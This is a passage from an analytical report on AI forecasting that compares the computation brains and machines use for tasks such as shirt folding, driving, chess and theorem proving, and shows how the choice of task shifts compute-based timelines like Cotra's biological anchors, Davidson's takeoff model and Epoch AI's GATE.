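Waymo's safety data don't include the computing power of its cars, so we can't calculate a compute ratio from them. The only obvious limit on that computing power is the car's electricity supply. The latest data-centre GPUs draw 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts each, and a car could perhaps power a few of them, which would allow up to about 1e16 FLOP/s. That limit is too high for us to tell whether driving takes less computation than a brain does.

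Rivière and Denain explain why navigation has advanced further than handling objects. A robot can usually cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but it will miss a glass if it reaches 10 centimetres to the side. Navigation also involves no contact forces, so skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably.

### Do robots fail for lack of computation?

A robot that fails while running on 2e13 FLOP/s may need 1e15 FLOP/s, but the failure alone doesn't show this. The robot might have been trained on too few examples, or its hands might be too clumsy.

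Chiam and colleagues argue that computation does hold robots back. A robot that takes too long to compute its next action will act on a situation that has already changed, whereas a chatbot can respond slowly. The manufacturer also has to pay for the computer in every robot, so designers choose an affordable chip first and then build a model that fits. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, the best chip for robots, performs roughly 2e14 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the computing power of a B200 data-centre GPU. A B200 would be impractical on a humanoid robot because it would drain the typical 2-kilowatt-hour battery in about an hour and a half, even without powering the motors. Most leading robot models therefore have only 5 to 14 billion parameters.

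Larger models would probably help robots. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, combined the results of 198 papers and found that robots' performance improves with more data, larger models and more computation. This doesn't show that a robot needs as much computation as a brain performs.

Several facts suggest that something other than compute matters more at present. π0.7 doesn't run on the robot, and its training prepares it for delays of up to 240 milliseconds, about twice as long as its slowest run takes, so Physical Intelligence could probably have used a somewhat larger model without slowing the robot down. Epoch AI concludes that training compute doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, because the largest robot models typically use about 1% as much as the leading models in other fields. Companies that could use a hundred times more training compute but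 haven't done so presumably expect little benefit from it with the data they have.

Robots have also improved without more training compute. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for π0.5 as for its predecessor, π0. Physical Intelligence quotes a company that uses these models in its customers' warehouses as saying that each generation from π0 to π0.6 brought a significant improvement. The company's staff still step in remotely when a robot gets stuck.

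McCarthy's 1976 challenge to Moravec also applies to physical work, since a shirt on a table stays still while a robot computes its next movement. If existing robots lacked only runtime compute, a company could run a much larger model for a minute before each movement and show a robot that slowly but reliably folds any garment or assembles any bookcase. Nobody seems to have demonstrated such a robot, which would show that speed was the main problem. A failed attempt wouldn't rule out a shortage of compute, because the larger model would also need suitable training.

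### Too few examples

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Robots have no comparable supply of training data, so companies collect much of it by having people steer robots by remote control. Online videos show people doing almost everything, but they don't record the forces and joint movements involved. Simulated data is cheaper to produce, but simulations reproduce friction and contact badly.

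The best evidence that data matters comes from an experiment by Ai and colleagues. They trained two versions of π0.7 with the same design and amount of data, one without the fifth of their robot data that covered the widest variety of tasks and the other without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Another experiment shows that a robot may be able to make the movements a task requires but be unable to combine them. π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could load the fryer when a person talked it through steps such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The researchers then trained a planning model on those spoken instructions, without recording any new movements, and the robot did about as well on its own.

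Shortages of data and computation aren't entirely separate problems, though. Larger networks tend to learn more from each example, so a company could partly make up for scarce data with more computation. π0.7's image generator may be an example. It makes the robot better at unfamiliar tasks, but it adds both computation and knowledge from web images and videos, so either could explain the improvement.

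### Clumsy hands

π0.7's robots pick things up with grippers that have two opposing fingers, and the model's input consists of camera images and joint positions, with no sense of touch. Rivière and Denain quote the designer of the household challenges, who called turning a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Other limits are even simpler. One company's cleaning robot can carry a rubbish bag out of a building but can't close it, because it has only one arm.

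Researchers can test whether poor hands explain robots' failures by having people control the robots remotely. If a skilled person can do a task through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the software is at fault. Robots learn most of their skills from recordings of people controlling them this way, so poor hands can't be the main reason they fail at those tasks. Poor hands could still explain why robots are slow and why companies don't attempt some jobs at all.

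In the shirt-folding test, the human operators failed about as often as π0.7 did. More computation might not have helped much, since a whole human brain was already controlling the robot arms. The operators might have done better with practice, so some of their failures were probably due to inexperience rather than the arms.

The evidence suggests that machines are limited mostly by a lack of data at unfamiliar tasks, and by their hands and sensors at the most delicate ones. Driving supports this view. It is the physical task at which machines have done best, and a car is easy for a computer to control, needs no hands, and collects data on every trip.

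### Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons

Erdil predicts that car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons will keep their jobs for longer because their work demands dexterity, not because it must be done in person. Teachers and pharmacists also mostly work in person, but their jobs don't require complex perception or movement. He counts the body as part of the brain's advantage, since eyes, ears and hands evolved alongside the brain circuits that use them.

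The prediction supports longer timelines if fast economic growth requires AI to do most kinds of work. Erdil has argued that it does, and he doesn't expect AI to speed up growth much until it has automated a large part of the economy. On that view, the date of transformative AI would depend on the large category of work that takes longest to automate, which could well be manual jobs, rather than on when AI can prove theorems.

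So far, the order of events has mostly matched his prediction. AI has proved famous conjectures, while robots still struggle with keys. Driving is a partial exception, because it demands a lot of perception and machines already do it commercially. But a plumber has to reach into a cramped space that is different in every house and judge by feel how tight a joint is. Robots can plug cables into the outside of a computer, but as of February 2026 none had tried to connect them inside the case, where there is less room and light.

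Erdil's prediction could come true without supporting a high value of F. If plumbing is hard to automate because nobody has enough recordings of plumbers at work, or because grippers can't sense when a screw thread catches, then a robot plumber might eventually run on 1e14 FLOP/s.

### If AI automates robotics research

Some people expect robots to follow quickly once AI can do research. Their premise, described in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that AI that does AI research could keep improving its own algorithms, faster and faster, without more hardware. The paper's author thinks the strongest objection is that a shortage of computation would slow this down.

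The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) applies the idea to robots. Its author, who also publishes as ameliakmichael, points out that robotics currently gains little from each new leading language model. Robot makers use small, freely available models to recognise objects and understand instructions, and these are already good enough for the purpose. A much more capable AI could help in other ways:

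- It could direct the robot itself, and leave the split-second adjustments to smaller models.
- It could build simulations realistic enough that robots trained in them need little or no practice in the real world.
- It could work out the missing forces and movements in existing videos, which would turn them into training data.
- It could invent better training methods.

Three of these would address the shortage of data, and none necessarily requires much new data from real robots. If they worked, robotics could improve suddenly, and forecasts based on how fast companies collect recordings would be too pessimistic. Erdil can't easily rule this out, because he also thinks better algorithms and artificial data can make up for missing examples in research.

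ameliakmichael is careful not to treat this as certain. Coding agents have transformed software without yet speeding up robotics dramatically, which may mean that there is no substitute for slow data collection. Conversely, the present methods might produce very good robots before leading AI models make much difference.

The argument is strongest if the main obstacle is a lack of data, and weaker if it is robot hands. AI could design a better hand in a simulation, but somebody would still have to build, test and mass-produce it. Chips would probably not run short first. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a million robot chips in 2030 would take only about 10,000 silicon wafers, and that supply would become tight only at tens of millions of chips per year. The robots' bodies would take longer, because the factories to build them on that scale don't exist yet.

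## One task, several or all: which tasks transformative AI requires

The compute ratios for the tasks discussed so far range from about one for folding shirts to more than 1e15 for adding two numbers. A forecaster can't choose one of them without first deciding what an AI system has to do to count as transformative.

### The cases side by side

The table assumes that a whole human brain does 1e15 FLOP/s.

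| Task | Age of the skill | Brain computation | Machine computation | Compute ratio | Economic importance | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges and movement (retina) | Old | 1e9 instructions/s, by assumption | 1e9 instructions/s | 1, by assumption | Low by itself | Weak |
| Naming objects in photographs (visual cortex) | Old | 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s | 1e12 FLOP/s | 0.1 to 1 (0.003 to 100 with other guesses) | Moderate | Weak; depends on a guessed share of the brain |
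| Sorting pictures after one example (honeybee) | Partly old | 2e10 FLOP per choice | 2e7 FLOP | 1,000 (0.2 with other guesses) | Low | Fair; nearly the same task for both |
| Adding two numbers | Recent | 2e15 FLOP | 1 FLOP | Over 1e15 | Computers already do it | Strong |
| Chess | Recent | 1.8e17 FLOP per move | 1.4e15 in 1997, 1.2e10 with 2016 software | 125, then 15 million | Almost none | Strong |
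| Reading and writing at human speed | Fairly recent | 1e15 FLOP/s | 2e12 FLOP/s (Kimi K3) | About 480 | High | Good on computation, mixed on quality of work |
| Freelance computer projects | Recent | 4.1e19 FLOP per project | 6e17 to 3e19 FLOP | 1.3 to 66, before counting failures | High | Rough; model size is a guess |
| Proving theorems | Recent | 1e15 FLOP/s | 2e13 FLOP/s for a model ten times K3's size | About 50 | High if the ability carries over to other research | Strong on ability, weak on computation |
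| Whole research projects | Recent, but may rely on an old ability to learn | 1e15 FLOP/s | No machine does it well enough | Unknown | Very high | Poor |
| Folding shirts with unfamiliar robot arms | Mostly old | 1e15 FLOP/s | About 1e15 FLOP/s | About 1 | High for manual work in general | Fair; one small test |
| Driving | Recent, but relies on old skills | 1e15 FLOP/s | Unknown, up to about 1e16 FLOP/s | Unknown | Moderate | Strong on safety, none on computation |

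All the brain figures except Moravec's retina figure come from Carlsmith's estimate or his method, so an error there would affect them all. If the brain does 1e14 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the ratios based on these figures fall by about a factor of ten but stay in the same order, so their order is more reliable than their values.

The ratios fit the evolutionary argument fairly well. Among the tasks where a machine is compared with a whole human brain, handling objects has the lowest ratio, and chess and arithmetic have the highest. Classifying photographs is a less clear case, because Carlsmith compared the classifier with a small part of the brain. Against the whole brain, the ratio would be about 1,000, twice Kimi K3's. The tasks also differ in more than how long evolution spent on each skill. Chess and arithmetic are narrow, while a robot has to process a stream of camera images. That data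 may explain the low ratio for shirt folding, regardless of how old the skill is.

The evidence is best for tasks that matter least to the economy. Programmers have measured the computation chess takes to within about a factor of ten, but nobody has a compute figure for a whole research project. The ratios are also skewed towards tasks that take little computation, because calculating a ratio requires a machine that already does the task about as well as a person. If a valuable task takes 1e17 FLOP/s, it won't have a ratio and will just look like something machines can't do yet.

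### Matching people at everything

Carlsmith's figure has to be enough for any task a human brain can do, so the most demanding task sets F. If seeing takes 1e15 FLOP/s and algebra takes 1e10, then 1e15 is enough for both, because the machine can do them one at a time. Carlsmith doesn't ask for a "superbrain" that could match the best person in every field at once. Under this definition, how little compute a machine needs to play chess or write letters doesn't affect F.

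Christiano had an argument that this maximum can't be far below what the brain itself does. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* gives it in more detail than Carlsmith's report does. It goes roughly like this:

1. The brain can do an enormous number of tasks, if every kind of input and every way of judging the result makes a different task.
2. Most methods work reasonably well on some family of inputs, even if they are wasteful on others.
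3. So there is probably at least one task, for some set of inputs, that takes up much of the brain's capacity and for which the brain's method is within a factor of 10 to 100 of the best possible one.
4. A machine that has to match the brain at everything must do that task too, and it can't do it with much less computation.

Christiano gives two examples from computing. The first is that computers in the 1960s were slow, but for jobs such as sorting a list they often used a method close to the best possible. The second is the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no settings makes a logical formula true. The crudest method is to try every combination. With n settings there are 2^n combinations, or about 1e15 when n is 50. Better methods are far faster on many formulas, but computer scientists roughly agree that no method does much better than the crude one on all of them.

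If the argument is right, it limits how low F can go. Suppose the brain uses half of its 1e15 FLOP/s on the task. A method ten times more efficient would still need 5e13 FLOP/s, and one 100 times more efficient would need 5e12. Both are more than Kimi K3 uses at human speed. The ratio of 15 million for chess could never apply to everything the brain does.

But that task might have no economic value. A company that uses logical formulas to plan deliveries needs to solve only the formulas that come up in its work, and a clever method may solve all of those quickly. The formulas that no method solves quickly could be puzzles that nobody needs to solve. Similarly, the brain's near-optimal task might be picking out faint patterns in visual noise of a kind that never occurs at work. A wider range of tasks makes Christiano's argument more convincing, but it also makes it more likely that the near-optimal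 task is worthless. A forecast would need a version of the argument that covers only valuable tasks, and that version is much less certain to succeed because the list of tasks is much shorter.

Christiano wanted to show that requiring a machine to work in a brain-like way would hardly change the estimate of how much compute it needs. The value of the tasks doesn't matter for that argument.

Folding shirts has real value and a compute ratio of about one, but that isn't enough to show that it is the task he predicted. The ratio compares the brain with the software of 2026, not with the best possible method. Chess had a ratio of only 125 when a machine first beat the world champion.

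Karnofsky describes Cotra's approach as estimating when developers will be able to afford to train a model for "the hardest tasks humans can do". His examples are learning science from teachers and textbooks, and then advancing it by asking questions, analysing data and writing papers. He says her forecast assumes such tasks need a model about the size of a brain. This conflates how hard a task is for people with how much computation it takes. Chess is hard for people but takes relatively little computation, and the same could be true of science. The task that takes the most computation could be one that any healthy adult finds easy.

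### Automating research

Karnofsky's threshold is AI that can automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement", which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). Such AI wouldn't have to match people at everything, and it could be one system or several. Karnofsky suggests that companies might build many specialised systems for their own purposes and later combine them to automate science, without paying for one enormous training run.

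If research is enough, then research sets F, and a machine that can't fold laundry could still be transformative. For proving theorems, an F of about 1e13 is easy to defend. But biologists also grow cells and repair equipment, and engineers build prototypes. If AI has to do all research, including this work, it needs the same skills as for other manual work, and F for that part could be close to 1e15.

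Cotra asks for less. Her automated scientist has to do only the hardest parts of science and engineering. Her other route to faster growth was to replace workers, and the two would work in different ways:

- **Replacing workers.** AI workers think faster than people do. Once they have taken over enough jobs, large parts of the economy could start growing at a pace closer to theirs almost immediately.
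- **Automating research.** Here the model doesn't raise growth directly. It develops some other technology that does, such as building things atom by atom or running copies of human brains on computers. Cotra wanted this second technology to be in use within a couple of years, so the model would have to speed up work on it by much more than a factor of ten.

Such a large speed-up leaves little time for work that AI can't accelerate. Suppose people would need 20 years to develop a technology, including two years of laboratory work. If AI did all the thinking instantly but the laboratory work took as long as before, development would take two years, which is only ten times faster. To speed it up further, AI would have to shorten the laboratory work too. It might do this without robots, by planning better so that fewer experiments are needed, or by directing thousands of human technicians at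 once. But experiments that depend on how fast cells grow or materials wear out would still take time.

The first route has a different weakness. It requires the model to be a close substitute for almost any worker, and if that includes manual workers, F has to be high enough for manual work too.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI will transform the world mainly through superhuman researchers (a "country of geniuses") or through automating everyday mental and physical work. Erdil, who discusses the question in Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, has long favoured the second view.

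### When growth depends on many tasks

If growth requires AI to do many kinds of work, there is no single point at which AI becomes transformative. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extends Cotra's framework to deal with this. Davidson measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it can readily do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so plumbing is partly cognitive because plumbers have to interpret what they see.

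Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20% of these tasks after training with 1e32 FLOP, and all of them after training with 1e36. These figures are for 2020 algorithms. He counts better algorithms as extra compute, so that one FLOP with newer software might be worth ten with the old, and calls the total "effective compute". The gap between the two figures is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight possible. His evidence for the size of the gap is indirect:

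- GPT-3's training took about 300 times as much compute as that of its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that it would take two more improvements of that size to get from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude.
- People with brains 10% larger score about five points higher on IQ tests. Extrapolated a very long way, a brain ten times larger would score 120 points higher, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might take 100 times as much training compute, so this suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude.
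- If 20% of tasks need only horizons of about ten seconds, while the rest need horizons of a month, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

The brain-size argument is the weakest, as Davidson partly recognises. It assumes that ability is a single quantity that rises with brain size, but a machine can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. This unevenness lets a fairly limited AI automate a lot of work, which would widen the gap.

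His figure for 20% may also be too high. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a model trained in 2026 would need about 1.4e29 FLOP to reach 1e32 in effective compute. That is nearly 300 times what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and probably much more than any developer has used so far. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 already does acceptable work on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. This suggests that 20% will take less than 1e32, but it doesn't prove that AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, because the projects aren't a representative sample of the economy.

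*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) is a later model of AI and economic growth, built by Epoch AI. It ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest and gives each its own training and runtime requirements. The table shows the default settings of both models.

| Setting | Davidson | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for every task | 1e36 FLOP | 3e36 FLOP |
| Training compute for easier tasks | 1e32 FLOP for 20% of tasks | About 3e30 FLOP to go beyond the 10% already automated |
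| Runtime compute | 1e16 FLOP/s for AI that can do every task | 3e7 FLOP/s for the easiest task, 3e16 FLOP/s for the hardest |
| How well tasks substitute for one another (ρ) | −0.5 | −0.65 |

In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, by about 15 percentage points per tenfold increase at the default settings. Its range for F comes from two reference points. The easiest task is reading printed characters, which early neural networks did with about a million FLOP per character. For the hardest, Epoch AI multiplied Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s by about 30, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This is the same kind of judgement as Cotra's tenfold allowance. The model interpolates between the two points, which gives the middle task an F of about 1e12 FLOP/s and happens to be close to what Kimi K3 uses at human speed.

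F isn't fixed for a given task in either model, because a developer can make up for too little training by using more compute to run the finished AI. By default in *GATE*, an AI trained with a tenth of the compute a task requires can still do the task with 100 times the runtime compute. Davidson cites a similar result from OpenAI, in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the AI 30 times larger. The first machine to do a job may therefore use far more runtime compute than later ones, as Deep Blue did.

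### How unfinished work holds back output

Both models combine tasks with a formula that economists often use:

Output = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and machines get done. A negative ρ means the tasks depend on one another, so a lot of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The dependence is stronger the further ρ is below zero.

Suppose an economy has two tasks, desk work and manual work, with half the workers doing each. The starting amount of each task is 1, and ρ is −0.5. When AI learns desk work, the desk workers move to manual jobs, which doubles the amount of manual work. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the amount of desk work is 100 and the amount of manual work is 2. The average of 100^−0.5 and 2^−0.5 is about 0.40, and raising this to the power of −2 gives 6.1.

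| Desk work | Manual work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 8 |
| Unlimited | 1 (nobody changes jobs) | 4 |

The first few copies of the AI raise output a lot, but going from 100 units of desk work to an unlimited amount raises it by less than a third. Output can exceed eight only with more manual work. Davidson gives a general version of this result. If AI automates a share x of all tasks and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). With his ρ of −0.5, automating 20% of tasks at most doubles output, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

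Suppose that desk work needs an F of 2e12 FLOP/s, like Kimi K3, and manual work needs 1e15, like the robot that folded shirts. A forecast of when output first takes off should then use 2e12, and a forecast of when output can keep growing without human labour should use 1e15. Neither should use the geometric mean, 4.5e13, which is more than desk work needs and too little for manual work.

Whether automating desk work alone would be transformative depends on how long the growth has to last. In her report, Cotra expects a transformative model trained in 2020 to double the economy in about four years. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so desk work could support that pace for at most about twelve years, and only if companies adopted the AI fast enough. At the faster pace she gave Filan, a doubling every two and a half years, the limit would be seven and a half years. After that, growth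 would slow until AI could also do manual work.

The ceiling of eight depends heavily on ρ, which nobody knows well. *GATE* lets users choose any value from −5 to −0.2. Its default of −0.65 would give a ceiling of 5.8 in the example, and the full range gives ceilings from 2.3 to 64. A forecaster who accepts a ceiling near 64 could reasonably ignore manual work for a long time, but with a ceiling near 2.3, manual work would stop growth almost immediately.

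The example also leaves out machines and buildings, which Davidson includes in his full model. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold if the economy had no more equipment than before. He thinks research on computer chips would go about 100 times faster, because equipment limits it less. The economy would use some of its higher output to build more equipment, so the sixfold limit wouldn't last.

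### One ranking for every task

Both models rank tasks in a single order, in which harder tasks need more training compute. The evidence on robots doesn't fit this ranking. A robot can use about as much runtime compute as a brain after a fairly small training run, while language models have a low F despite enormous training runs. A model that treated desk and manual work separately would need at least two rankings.

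Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* does not distinguish manual from cognitive work, and that this probably matters a great deal because AI has advanced more slowly in the physical world. It left the distinction out partly because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or of what it takes for robots to do them. Neither model includes training data, although a lack of data seems to limit robots more than a lack of computation does.

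Davidson assumes that AI can automate research on software and chips slightly more easily than other work, so that it might do 40% of those research tasks when it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy. This research then speeds up further AI progress. But his model doesn't let AI speed up research in other fields, such as medicine or materials, and *GATE* holds all technology outside AI constant. Cotra's automated scientist and the AI that Karnofsky describes would both raise growth by inventing such technology. The models are therefore much better suited to studying Cotra's first route, in which AI takes over existing jobs, and can't show whether automating research alone would be enough.

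## How the choice of task moves the forecast

Suppose two forecasters agree about the brain and the price of chips, but one thinks that automating theoretical research is enough to transform the economy and the other thinks that AI must match people at everything. The first might set F, the model's runtime compute, at 1e13 FLOP/s, and the second at Cotra's 1e16. Their forecasts could differ by almost two decades or about five years, depending on how fast they expect computing and algorithms to improve.

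### Why runtime compute counts almost twice

F enters Cotra's formula twice, because she sets P, the number of parameters, at about F/30. With H as the horizon length, the formula becomes:

Training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × (F/30)^0.8

Training compute therefore rises as F^1.8. Cutting F by a factor of 1,000 cuts training compute by 1,000^1.8, which is about 250,000, or 10^5.4. Cotra rounds this up and counts each order of magnitude in F as about two in training compute. With H at one second, the formula gives:

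| F (FLOP/s) | Where the figure comes from | Parameters | Tries | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 | Cotra's central figure | 3e14 | 7e14 | 7e30 |
| 1e15 | The brain, or the robot that folded shirts | 3e13 | 1e14 | 1e29 |
| 5e13 | Shah's guess from the bee study | 2e12 | 1e13 | 5e26 |
| 1e13 | Theorem proving | 3e11 | 3e12 | 3e25 |
| 2e12 | Kimi K3 at human speed | 7e10 | 8e11 | 2e24 |

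Developers have already done training runs larger than 3e25 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5e26 in 2025, roughly 18 times as much. Developers seldom publish such figures, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch AI data showing that the compute available for the largest runs grows about 3.6-fold per year. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives about 4e25 FLOP for the largest runs of mid-2023 and 2e27 for those of mid-2026. So if an F of 1e13 and a one-second horizon were enough, a developer could have trained a transformative model in 2023. With an F of 1e16, the same horizon would require nearly 4,000 times the compute of a mid-2026 run, without allowing for better algorithms.

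No model trained in 2023 made the economy grow ten times faster, so F or H has to be higher than that, or developers lacked something the formula leaves out, such as suitable training data.

The power of 1.8 also depends on the parameter count, P, falling in proportion to F. If a developer cut F a thousandfold but kept all 3e14 parameters, training compute would fall only a thousandfold, to about 7e27 FLOP. Kimi K3 has about 40 times as many total parameters as Cotra's ratio implies, and using its actual count raises the formula's result from 2e24 to about 3e25 FLOP.

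### The task also sets the horizon

A year has about 3e7 seconds, so raising the horizon H from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude to training compute. A thousandfold cut in F removes 5.4 orders of magnitude, and raising H from one second to three days would cancel that out.

A task with a low F can therefore take more training compute than one with a high F. A robot that folds shirts may need an F of 1e15 FLOP/s, but it takes only a couple of minutes to see whether it has folded one properly. With an H of two minutes, the formula gives about 1e31 FLOP. A model that does research with an F of 1e13 FLOP/s and an H of one year would need about 9e32 FLOP, around 70 times as much. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games makes such a long horizon doubtful, but a forecaster who takes F from research also has to choose an H for research.

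Most jobs combine skills that show results at different speeds. Cotra considered several ways to average them:

- If quick practice teaches nearly everything, the effective horizon is short.
- If 1% of the training has to consist of year-long episodes, the effective horizon is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days. Making the other 99% quick saves only two orders of magnitude.
- The amount of training might shrink as the horizon grows. Suppose that a fraction q of the training goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. With a q of 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. With a q of 0.2, it is 4.4 years.

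The two values of q lead to training requirements about five orders of magnitude apart, nearly the gap that a thousandfold change in F would produce. Nobody has measured q for any job. Cotra began her investigation leaning towards the second view and finished very uncertain. She thought different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement among people she had talked to about timelines.

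### From FLOP to years

A date also depends on how fast developers can increase training compute. *Biological Anchors* gives the growth rates that Cotra assumed. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of national GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. A simplified version of her calculation, with one value for each input, goes like this:

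1. A dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020, so it buys 4e17 in 2025. A billion dollars then buys 4e26 FLOP.
2. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, each FLOP in 2025 does the work of four in 2020. The run is worth 1.6e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.
3. After 2025, spending, prices and algorithms together multiply this figure by about 2.5 per year. Each order of magnitude takes about 2.6 years.
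4. Around 2042, spending reaches 1% of American GDP, if GDP grows by 3% per year. From then on, each order of magnitude takes about four years.

The first step was very accurate, since training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP in 2025. The second was much too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, which used Epoch AI's data. In these data, algorithms improved threefold per year and physical compute grew 3.6-fold, for a combined growth of 10.7-fold per year. At that rate of algorithmic progress, training Grok 4 would have taken about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 75 times what Cotra's rates imply for 2025.

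The table shows when a developer could supply the compute for each combination of F and H. The last column starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025 and assumes that 10.7-fold growth continues.

| F (FLOP/s) | H | Training compute (FLOP) | Year at Cotra's rates | Year at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 | 1 second | 7e30 | 2034 | 2027 |
| 1e16 | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 2048 | 2031 |
| 1e16 | 1 year | 2e38 | 2060 | 2034 |
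| 1e13 | 1 second | 3e25 | Before 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 1e13 | 8.8 hours | 9e29 | 2032 | 2026 |
| 1e13 | 1 year | 9e32 | 2040 | 2029 |

The second row uses Cotra's F and the middle of her medium range for H, and gives a date close to her median of about 2050. At her growth rates, a thousandfold cut in F brings the date forward by 16 years for the medium horizon and 20 for the long one, but at the measured rates the same cut brings it forward by only about five years in both cases. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year delays a model with an F of 1e16 by 26 years at her rates and by about seven at the measured ones.

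The choice of task therefore matters less when compute and algorithms improve faster. But the measured rates may not last. Five more years of 3.6-fold annual growth would make the largest training run use about 600 times as much physical compute, which someone would have to fund. A forecaster who expects spending to level off should expect longer gaps between the dates for different tasks.

Growth rates can even affect the forecast more than the anchors do. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the results of running Cotra's model with inputs from a forecasting tournament. With the inputs of the superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, the model gave a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070, which put the median arrival date after that year. When asked directly in the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median probability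 of only 3.75%, so they evidently had doubts beyond Cotra's growth rates.

### What the bee study did to the date

Shor put the honeybee study's result into Cotra's full model and left her other inputs unchanged. Assuming a transformative model about 1,000 times more efficient than the brain moved the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor advised moving it only to about 2045, because the comparison with bees was so uncertain. Shah also arrived at about 2045, using a smaller correction in which a transformative model uses a twentieth of the brain's compute.

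These shifts are smaller than the simplified calculation suggests. With an F of 1e12 and a horizon of 8.8 hours, that calculation gives 1.4e28 FLOP, which a developer could afford in 2027 at Cotra's rates. Her full model moves less partly because the lifetime and evolution anchors don't depend on an assumed size for the AI model. She gives those two anchors a combined weight of 15% and reserves another 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

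Cotra also lowered the probability of compute requirements that developers could already meet. She gave no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, halving it at 1e25. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, or at least a very profitable one. A smaller F puts more of the distribution below 1e27, so the correction shifts the forecast back towards larger requirements. The correction is a sensible use of evidence, and it limits how far any single comparison with an animal can move the date.

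She had considered a model as small as Shor's. She thought the most likely way for the lifetime anchor to be right was for a model to run on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s and train with horizons of one to ten seconds. She considered such a small model quite unlikely, because it would mean human designs were much more efficient than brains. Language models that run on about 1e12 FLOP/s at human speed now do useful office work, which makes the first condition look more plausible than it did in 2020. But they haven't transformed the economy, so they don't show that she was wrong to give the lifetime anchor only 5%.

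### What Cotra got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult things right. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but she left out the growing length of training runs. She expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold per year, mostly because of her low estimate of algorithmic progress.

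Davidson's extension of her model, which lets AI speed up its own development, had moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date became 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her figure for algorithms came mainly from a paper on image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much training compute a network needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months.

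She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative task until a transformative model exists. Such a task might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Both arguments were reasonable but moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Even without them, halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement per year.

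According to Alexander, later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found the obvious ways to save compute on it, while many more remained to be found at the frontier. The choice of task therefore did seriously skew Cotra's forecast, but through the rate of algorithmic progress, which she took from a task that poorly represented the work she wanted to forecast.

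This was easy to miss in a test Alexander had run four years earlier. In *Biological Anchors*, he changed the weights on the anchors, lowered the cap on spending and the growth of GDP, slowed the fall in hardware prices, and assumed faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he remarked that the changes didn't do much. But faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward, while lower spending and slower hardware progress push it back, so changing them all at once hid how much the algorithms mattered.

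Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out a related weakness in 2022. Cotra used single values rather than probability distributions for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve, so he thought her forecast was too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typically forecast.

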